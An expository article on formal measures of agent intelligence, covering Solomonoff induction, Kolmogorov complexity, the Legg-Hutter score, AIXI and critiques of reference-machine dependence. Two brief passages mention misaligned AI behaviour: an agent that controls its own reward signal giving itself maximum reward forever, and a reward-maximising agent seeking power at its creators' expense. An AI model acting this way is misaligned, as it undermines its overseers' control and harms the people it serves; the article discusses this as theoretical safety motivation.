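# Formal measures of agent intelligence based on predicting environments and other agents

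## Agents, environments and the preference for simple explanations

A formal measure of agent intelligence mathematically defines a score for how well any agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, does across a very large class of situations. The idea grew out of algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin started in the 1960s and which measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure, which averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. Other researchers have since changed the weights, the definition of success, or the contents of the environments, which in some versions include other agents. Most of this work uses a model of how an agent interacts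 with an environment and a rule for how much each possible environment should count.

### Actions, rewards and value

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes its model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Nothing else passes between them. The reward takes the place of instructions, just as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog a trick that nobody could explain to it. The goal is therefore part of the environment, which determines when rewards arrive.

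Their example is a guessing game. Each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads (0, 1 or 2) and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, guessing 1 wins half the time and any other guess wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and switch to a better guess.

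A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from everything seen so far. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "keep count and adapt". Formally, a policy, written π, gives a probability for each possible action after each possible history. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible observation and reward after each history.

Rewards come at different times, so which of two policies scores higher in an environment can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 over 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1.0 per round. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to about 900 after 1,000. The usual way to settle such comparisons is discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* steps ahead by γ^i, for some number γ between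 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten steps away and 0.004 if it is a hundred. Dividing by the sum of all the discount factors keeps the total between 0 and 1.

The trouble is that γ fixes how far ahead the agent cares, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 20 steps here, and for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter get rid of the parameter by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The value of policy π in environment μ is then just the expected sum of rewards:

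V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

### Measuring simplicity

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can rely only on its history, and any history is consistent with many environments. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a question like those in IQ tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The expected answer is 10, from the rule 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, and its next value is 58.

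Data alone do not favour one prediction about unseen cases over another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. If an unknown function has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, and its values at three inputs are known, about 288 quintillion functions still fit. At any other input, these functions split evenly among the 19 outputs. Experience with earlier problems does not help either, because predicting what kind of problem comes next is another problem of the same form. So every learner that beats chance starts with some bias that it did not get from data. Solomonoff chose a bias towards short computer programs.

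To make "short" precise one needs a fixed computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised one, now known as a Turing machine: a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine when its input includes a description of that machine, much as a laptop runs whatever software its owner installs. Choose one universal machine, U, and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

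K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity, because its program has to contain the string almost verbatim. Most strings are like this, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be compressed by more than ten bits. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A fair coin is therefore a very simple environment, even though a record of its tosses is not a simple string.

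The simplicity prior gives an object of complexity K the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit in the object's shortest program halves its weight. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) presents the prior as a combination of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that agrees with the observations, so every computable explanation gets some weight. William of Ockham preferred the simplest explanation, so that one gets the most weight.

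For these weights to act as probabilities, their sum must not exceed 1. If every binary string counted as a program, the sum would be infinite, because there are 2^n strings of length n, each with weight 2^(−n), so every length would contribute 1. The sum stays within the limit if the machine's programs are prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another, as in the set 0, 10, 110, 111. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin and write down a bit each time until the bits spell a valid program. The chance of spelling a particular program p is 2^(−length(p)). Because no program begins another, one run of tosses can spell at most one of them, so these events are mutually exclusive and their chances add up to at most 1. For the four programs above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. This limit is known as Kraft's inequality. The simplicity prior counts only one shortest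 program per object, so its sum obeys the same limit.

### Solomonoff's prediction rule

According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff set out the basic ideas in a report of November 1960 as a way around difficulties in applying Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. His rule for predicting the next bit of a sequence, now called Solomonoff induction, uses every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives each the weight 2^(−length). The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the total weight that comes from programs that continue with 0. In symbols, this is M(x0)/M(x), where x is the data so far and M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x.

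A simple example with three programs illustrates the rule. The program lengths are invented, and a real reference machine would have infinitely many other candidate programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 for ever | 4 bits | 1/16 = 32/512 | 00000… |
| B: repeat 01 | 6 bits | 1/64 = 8/512 | 01010… |
| C: repeat 01011 | 9 bits | 1/512 | 01011… |

Suppose the first bit is 0. All three programs are consistent with it, and their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. Program A predicts 0 next and the other two predict 1, so the rule gives the second bit a probability of 32/41, or 78%, of being 0. The second bit turns out to be 1, which rules out A, the shortest program, and leaves B and C with weights in the ratio 8 : 1. B and C agree on the third and fourth bits, but B predicts 0 for the fifth and C predicts 1, so the rule gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If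 the fifth bit is 0, only B remains and the rule makes no more errors. If it is 1, the rule continues with C, which it had kept at a lower weight.

If a program of K bits generates the sequence, such a predictor's total error is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K, even over an infinite sequence. The error on each bit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the correct bit. The program always matches the data, so M of the data never drops below 2^(−K). M of the data is also the product of the values of p, so the sum of −ln p is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the total error has the same bound. In the toy case, with B as the true source and the three weights rescaled to sum to 1, the same argument gives a bound of ln(41/8), about 1.63. The actual total is 32/41 + 1/9, about 0.89.

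If the predictor must guess a bit each time, it is wrong only when it gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) therefore bounds the total number of mistakes at about 1.4 times the program's length.

Solomonoff proved a more general version in 1978, for sequences that involve chance. If μ is the true probability rule behind the sequence, the error at each step is the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to the next bit, averaged over the sequences that μ might produce. As Hutter and colleagues state the theorem, the sum of these errors over all steps is at most K(μ)(ln 2)/2. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs.

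The condition is that μ be computable. The predictor need not know μ, and the data need not be independent or settle into a steady pattern. Legg and Hutter consider computability a mild condition because there is no evidence that a Turing machine could not simulate the physical universe in this probabilistic sense. A weaker guarantee holds even without the condition. Ebtekar and colleagues score a predictor by its log loss, the sum of log(1/p) over the probabilities p that it gave to what actually happened. On any sequence, even one picked by an adversary, the log loss of a weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of each member by at most log(1/weight), where the weight is that member's. For a member with weight 2^(−100), the difference is at most 100 bits in total. This guarantee is of little use on a sequence that no program predicts well, since even the best program's log loss is then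 high.

These bounds limit the total number of errors, but not when they occur. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. The total bound allows roughly a million errors. Once the image has appeared in full, however, the bound on the remaining errors depends on the complexity of the source given what the predictor has already seen. That complexity is tiny because a short program can copy the image again.

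### The reference machine and the limits of computation

All these quantities depend on U. The invariance theorem limits how much. If V is another universal machine, some program lets V imitate U, and putting that interpreter in front of any program for U produces a program for V. Therefore

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x. The same holds with the machines swapped, with its own constant. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, adds a technical warning. A machine that accepts only programs written out twice in a row is still universal, but it doubles every complexity, so the theorem needs machines that can imitate others at a fixed extra cost.

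A fixed constant hardly matters for long and complex strings, but for short ones it can outweigh everything else, and the theorem doesn't limit its size. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however complex, someone could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, by wiring the string into the hardware. They ask for a "natural" machine without such built-in biases, but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine also makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

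A second difficulty is that no program can compute K. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this with a version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be named in under twenty words" seems to name that number in eleven words. If some program did compute K, we could use it to write a second program that goes through the numbers in order and prints the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. Suppose the search routine and the program for K together take 10,000 bits, and writing down "a million" takes about 20 more. The second program would then be roughly 10,020 bits long and would print a number that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

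One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs up to a certain length for t steps, noting the shortest that has printed x, then increasing t and repeating. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But a shorter program that is still running might later print x or might run forever, and by Turing's result on the halting problem, no general method can tell which. Vitányi shows that whatever the time limit, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

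The prior cannot be computed either, because at any point in the calculation, some programs that count toward the total weight M(x) may not yet have printed x. Nor can any computable predictor match Solomonoff's. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs it and always outputs the bit it considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. Solomonoff's rule makes only finitely many mistakes on each computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

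Leonid Levin's remedy was to charge programs for their running time as well as their length. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the definition of Levin complexity:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }

With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that prints a string x in 2³⁰ steps scores 20 + 30 = 50, and a 40-bit program that prints x in 2⁵ steps scores 40 + 5 = 45, so here the longer program determines Kt. Kt is computable because some program prints x verbatim with a known score c, and any program with a lower score must be shorter than c bits and finish in fewer than 2^c steps. This leaves a finite list of programs to run, each for a limited number of steps, so the search ends even if some of them would never halt. The search can still take time exponential in Kt, which can make it impractical.

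### From prediction to action

The predictor described so far only observes. To act well, an agent must also consider how good or bad each outcome would be, so the best action may not be the one that suits the most likely outcome. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a test indicates that a patient has a 10% chance of having cancer. Failing to treat a cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for treating the patient and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for sending the patient home, so treatment is the better choice even though the patient is probably healthy.

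An agent's actions also change what happens next. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide on which rewards halve each round. Resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the following round, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k). An agent that considers only the next reward rests for ever and receives 1/32 + 1/64, about 0.05, in the first two rounds. An agent that can predict two rewards ahead climbs first, because climbing and then sliding gives 0 + 1/4.

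An agent can plan by treating programs as candidate models of its environment. Each program takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The agent discards the programs that disagree with its history, weights the rest by 2^(−length), and uses them to forecast the rewards of each possible course of action. It then takes the first step of the best course and repeats the process after the next observation. AIXI, Hutter's idealised and uncomputable agent, does this over all programs at once. Learning is harder for an agent than for a passive predictor, whose predictions don't affect what it sees next. The agent sees only what follows the actions it takes, so if it never climbs a slide, it gets no evidence about the ride down.

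## The Legg-Hutter score: average success over all computable environments

AIXI is a single agent. To compare agents, Legg and Hutter needed a score that would apply to any agent, whatever its senses, language or construction. They started from existing definitions of intelligence.

### From seventy definitions to one

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, stressed judgement and good sense. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, H. Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and E. G. Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure.

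Most of the definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual that interacts with its surroundings, connect it with success at some goal, and require the individual to adapt to goals and surroundings it could not fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had already published nearly the same sentence in a 2005 conference poster, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*.

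Legg and Hutter's definition names no mental faculties. A statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s lists several, including reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that lacked one of them would fail in some environments, and a machine might succeed through abilities that humans don't have. They also leave out efficiency, which several AI researchers had included. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

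The Legg-Hutter score depends only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would get a high score if it succeeded in a huge range of environments.

### The formula

The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon. The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is μ's weight under the simplicity prior. In terms of the informal definition, V represents the ability to achieve goals, the sum covers the wide range of environments, and the goals are part of the environments. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) credits Dobrev with pioneering the idea and Legg and Hutter with a more elegant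 version.

The score has to weight some computable environments more than others because there are infinitely many of them. If they all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity, and if they all had zero weight, every agent would score zero. Including uncomputable environments would make weighting even harder, because there would be too many environments to put in a list and most would have no finite description.

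Because its weights are unequal, the score also isn't subject to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, from which critics such as Edmonds concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. The theorem is roughly that all search methods do equally well on average when every problem has the same weight.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments larger weights so that agents gain, on average, from using Ockham's principle. They illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the 13th note any sensible player is saying yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player loses this game, yet made the better choice given the evidence. The score favors that choice in most cases, because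 a program with an arbitrary exception for round 13 is usually longer than the same program without it, and so has less weight.

The score weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty, and a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one with intricate relationships between actions and observations, which takes a long program to specify but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal.

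The cap on total reward keeps the score finite. Without it, an environment could give a reward of 1 in every round forever. An agent that earned this reward in every round and one that earned it in every tenth round would both have an infinite total, so this environment would make both scores infinite, however small its weight. With the cap, every V is at most 1, and the weights sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

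Legg and Hutter describe reward as an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches a hot stove. This is their reply to the objection that the real universe has no such cap on rewards: the universe doesn't give out rewards at all. Strictly, then, the model should have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards. The cap would apply to the goal system. They include the goal system in the environment for convenience. They do not put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever.

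### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Agent A gets all the available reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two. Agent B gets half the available reward in the simplest and all of it in the other two.

| Environment | Weight | Value of A | Value of B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
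| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0156 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.25** | **0.203** |

A, the specialist in the simplest environment, scores higher, although its unweighted average is 0.33 and B's is 0.83. B is already perfect in the other environments, so it could overtake A only by raising its value in the simplest one from 0.5 to more than 0.6875.

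These complexities are relative to a reference machine, and on another machine the order of the environments, and with it the winner, could change.

### How simple agents compare

Nobody can calculate an agent's true score, because K is uncomputable and the sum is infinite. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore estimates it by running agents on a sample of programs. Legg and Hutter instead use theoretical arguments to compare a few simple agents.

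An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularities, not even simple ones. An agent that deliberately failed could score even lower. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because inverting every reward turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high value in the chess environment. But chess takes many bits to describe, so it has little weight in the score, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in other environments. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to modify Deep Blue before it could play the new game.

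The next agent is a basic learner that keeps a table of observation-action pairs, with statistics on the reward that followed each pair. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue, because many environments have at least some structure that such a table can capture. They rank the random agent below every agent that isn't actively trying to do badly.

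The basic learner fails in an environment that gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. It only needs to alternate between "up" and "down", but its table doesn't record its last action. After a rewarded switch to "up", it therefore tends to choose "up" again, which earns nothing. A second learner, whose table covers the last two rounds, learns to alternate. A third adds together the next two expected rewards, so it climbs the playground slide, while the others mostly rest at the bottom. Each agent generalises the one before, and Legg and Hutter conclude that each scores higher.

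That conclusion is plausible, but Legg and Hutter haven't proved it. A table that covers two rounds has many more entries to fill than one that covers a single round, so it learns more slowly where the extra memory doesn't help. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how the environments are weighted. Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They also leave open how high a human would score. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human sense organs, and they allow that some learning algorithms might not be far behind.

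### Why AIXI has the maximum score

The top of the scale is easier to identify. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, rewrite the score in one step:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) = V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a mixture of all the environments, which we can think of as choosing one at random. In the three-environment example, it places the agent in the simplest environment with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/16 and in the third with probability 1/64, and otherwise gives no reward. Agent A's expected reward is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25, which is its score. In general, an agent's expected reward in ξ is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the individual environments, so its score over all environments equals its value in the single environment ξ.

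AIXI is the policy that maximises value in ξ:

AIXI = the π for which V(π, ξ) is largest

So no agent can have a higher score, provided that AIXI and the score use the same reference machine.

For example, suppose such an agent is scored on two environments, each with a left and a right button and two rounds. The first environment, of 2 bits, rewards pressing left, and the second, of 4 bits, rewards pressing right. A correct press earns 0.1 in round one and 0.9 in round two. The best policy presses left first, because the first environment has four times the weight of the second. If no reward comes, the agent knows that it is in the second environment and presses right. Its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.9, or about 0.306. Starting with the right button would give about 0.288.

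No policy can get the full reward in both environments, because they look the same until the first press. AIXI faces the same limit over a larger set of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) states that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior. AIXI also does not need a separate drive to explore. It tries something unfamiliar when the expected gain from what it might learn is greater than the reward it expects to give up, and it stops when it is sufficiently certain.

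Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had earlier defined to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's place at the top is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence. Theorems about what AIXI can do are better evidence. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that its performance converges to the optimum in every environment where a general agent can achieve this. This condition excludes environments where one wrong move at the start does permanent damage.

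### Prediction counts only through reward

AIXI relies on an interactive version of Solomonoff's rule, but the formula for Υ has no term for predictive accuracy. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent can get a perfect score there without predicting anything. An agent that predicted every observation correctly but chose its actions badly would score low in almost every environment.

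Some environments reward prediction alone. Suppose the agent has to guess the next bit of a sequence, and a correct guess in round *k* gives a reward of 2^(−k), so that a perfect predictor earns 1 in total. A predictor that gets only the first three bits wrong earns 1/8, while one that gets only the first three right earns 7/8. The second predictor therefore has seven times the value of the first in this environment. Solomonoff's error bounds weight every bit equally, and by that standard the second predictor is much worse, because it makes infinitely many mistakes.

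### Hibbard's two complaints

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) argues that the score differs in two ways from how people judge human intelligence. First, nearly all the credit comes from a few simple environments. For any ε > 0, all but finitely many environments together contribute less than ε to the score. Second, reward counts from the first step, so the agent has no time to learn before it is scored.

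*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) states that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The 100-bit figure needs some caution, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight but also allows up to twice as many programs. Complex environments can therefore matter jointly even when each is negligible. If the worked example had four environments of 6 bits and agent B were perfect in all of them, B would tie with A at 0.25, and a fifth such environment would put B ahead. Hibbard's own statement is still a mathematical fact. Because the weights have a finite sum, the total weight of all environments above a complexity threshold can be made as small as one likes by raising the threshold.

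The best reply to this objection is that it applies to any weighted sum over infinitely many environments. If the weights are positive and their total is finite, all but finitely many of them must add up to almost nothing, whether or not simple environments get more weight. Avoiding the objection therefore requires giving up the sum, as Hibbard does. He proposes grading an agent by the most difficult set of environments it can master in a hierarchy of such sets.

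Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Ockham's principle and pointing out that a complex environment may be easy. This is a good reason to base the weights on complexity, but a less convincing reason to give hard problems so little credit, because Hibbard claims only that environments with longer programs are usually more difficult, and one easy exception doesn't refute that. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* also objects to using a universal distribution in place of an actual measure of difficulty.

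Legg and Hutter had discussed learning time in connection with Woodrow's definition, asking whether a young child, who learns fast but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid, is as intelligent as the adult. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work. They therefore take intelligence to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. If a score ignored the early rounds, an agent that learned a game in ten rounds would rate the same as one that needed ten million.

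The sum also includes environments that allow a period of practice. For any game, there is another version that gives rewards only after the first thousand rounds. Its program is only a few bits longer, enough to specify a delay and the number 1,000, though each extra bit halves its weight.

Even so, Hibbard has a point. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that when rewards are the only instructions, an agent has to learn what the task is as well as how to solve it. A person placed in one of these environments would spend the first rounds finding out what the buttons do, while an agent whose built-in habits happened to suit the game would already be collecting rewards. To distinguish an agent that learns an environment quickly from one whose habits happen to suit it, the score relies on averaging over many environments, and that average gives the most weight to the simplest ones.

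### From rewards to utility functions

AIXI and the score both assume that goals arrive as a stream of rewards. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, called for restating both in terms of utility functions and questioned the cap on total reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) restates AIXI this way. Part of the motive is safety, because an agent that maximises an external reward signal would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Wyeth and Hutter would like users to be able to specify the agent's goal directly.

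In their version, a utility function *u* assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. The agent maximises the expected value of *u* instead of the expected sum of rewards, as in the original, so environments need to produce only observations. This is close to the three-part model that Legg and Hutter mentioned in 2007, in which the goal is outside the environment.

Legg and Hutter's cap of 1 on total reward keeps values finite but does not guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy. Consider a game that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the round in which the agent first presses a button. Pressing in round 2 earns 0.5, pressing in round 10 earns 0.9, and waiting one more round is always better. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so there is no optimal policy. Discount factors with a finite sum guarantee that one exists, because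 rewards in the distant future then make hardly any difference.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring *u* to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial stretch of a history must determine its utility to within any chosen margin. The waiting game's utility function is not continuous, because after a million rounds without a press, the final utility could still be 0 or almost 1. They prove that an optimal policy exists when *u* is continuous.

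Another problem is that some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, and because of the halting problem no procedure can remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations then add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, in which case *u* must also assign utilities to histories that end. One can also interpret it as ignorance about what happens next, and for this case Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that assumes the worst continuation.

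The interpretation can change what the agent should do. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards in round *t* are multiplied by 2^(−t). If the end means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3 and always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in every round, the smallest this environment allows. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3 and is the better policy. When the smallest possible reward is 0, both interpretations give the original value, because the worst continuation gives no reward, just as death does.

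Wyeth and Hutter generalise the agent but do not propose a new intelligence score. To define one, they would have to choose one utility function or average over many, and averaging would again require choosing weights. The reward version needs no separate choice because its prior over environments is also a prior over goals.

### The score as a continuum

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind first released in June 2026 and whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the score to discuss how far AI might develop. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. As a rough standard for such a group, the report suggests tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem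 with 2010 technology. AIXI is beyond ASI, at the end of the continuum, and real systems can only approximate it.

Genewein and colleagues state that their use of the score is "not literal", and they calculate no scores and set no thresholds. They use the continuum to argue that exact boundaries are unnecessary, as long as the scores of AGI and ASI differ significantly. Hibbard's complaint about simple environments is relevant to this assumed difference. If two systems were both near-perfect in the environments that carry most of the weight, their scores would be close, even if only one of them could do the work of a whole research field.

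According to the report, the class of all computable tasks may be too broad for comparisons with people. One could limit it to tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A milder option is to give such tasks more weight. The class also includes all computable cooperative tasks, according to the report, but it remains an open question whether that is enough for the score to cover social ability.

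Comparing AIXI with present-day systems also requires care, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with only its prior, whereas a trained language model has already learned from a large part of the internet. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the proper counterpart to AIXI is the model's architecture together with its training algorithm, judged by the average reward it accumulates over its whole lifetime, including while it is still learning. For a comparison with the trained model, AIXI would first need the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks approaches the full range the score covers.

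## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant number of bits. A change of 100 bits is negligible relative to a complexity of a million bits, but it can change the environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter score by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, because the score uses complexity as an exponent. Environments with short programs dominate the score, so a new machine can change the agents' ranking just by giving short programs to different environments.

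The three-environment example shows how easily the ranking can change. The environments had complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits, and agent A, which succeeds only in the simplest one, scored 0.25, while the more versatile agent B scored 0.203. The ranking would reverse on a machine where the same environments have complexities of 6, 4 and 2 bits, because A would then succeed only in the most complex one.

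| Environment | New weight | Value of A | Value of B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits before, 6 now | 1/64 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 |
| 4 bits on both | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 bits before, 2 now | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.016** | **0.320** |

B's score is now about twenty times A's, although both agents behave exactly as before and no complexity has changed by more than four bits.

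### How one environment can decide the score

Legg and Hutter warned that the choice of machine can affect how agents compare, and they discussed limiting the machine's complexity. Hibbard (2009), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that an unbiased score needs some restriction of this kind. The proof is in the extended version of an earlier paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). Choose any environment, say chess, and any universal machine U₀. Then design a new machine with these rules:

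- The one-bit program 1 runs the chess environment.
- A program that starts with between one and ten 0s, followed by a 1, never halts.
- If a program starts with eleven 0s, the machine runs the rest of it on U₀.

The new machine is universal because it can run any program for U₀ with 11 extra bits. Chess has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs a program that starts with eleven 0s, so the others have a total weight of at most 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. An agent's score is therefore half its value at chess, plus at most 0.0005 from all other environments. Requiring more 0s would make that contribution as small as one likes. On this machine, Deep Blue would come close to the highest possible score.

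The same method can lower AIXI's ranking. For any number n, some environment contains a table of what AIXI would do in the first n steps, gives AIXI no reward in those steps and gives another agent the full reward. If most of the available reward comes early, the other agent can rank above AIXI on a machine where this environment has a one-bit program. This is possible because AIXI is guaranteed the maximum score only on the reference machine used to define it.

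One cannot avoid the choice of reference machine by weighting all environments equally, either. Hibbard proves a version of the No Free Lunch theorem for finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all such environments with the same number of states have the same weight, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

### Dogmatic priors

Hutter and Jan Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice of reference machine can ruin the agent's behavior as well as its score. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from such a choice because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on its errors. But if AIXI's prior leads it to avoid an action, it never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

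Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any universal mixture ξ, a weighted mixture that gives every computable environment positive weight. They shrink all these weights by the same factor and give the freed weight to one environment of their choice. The result is still a universal mixture.

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "do nothing".
2. Define an environment ν that produces the same observations and rewards as ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first departure from π, the reward is 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
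3. Choose a small number ε and form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

With ε = 0.01, an agent that uses ξ′ starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of ν. While it follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds don't change. Leike and Hutter discount future rewards and rescale them so that the most an agent can still earn is always 1. An action that departs from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 1/101, just under 0.01. If the expected value of following π is more than 0.01, the agent keeps to π, which is optimal given its prior.

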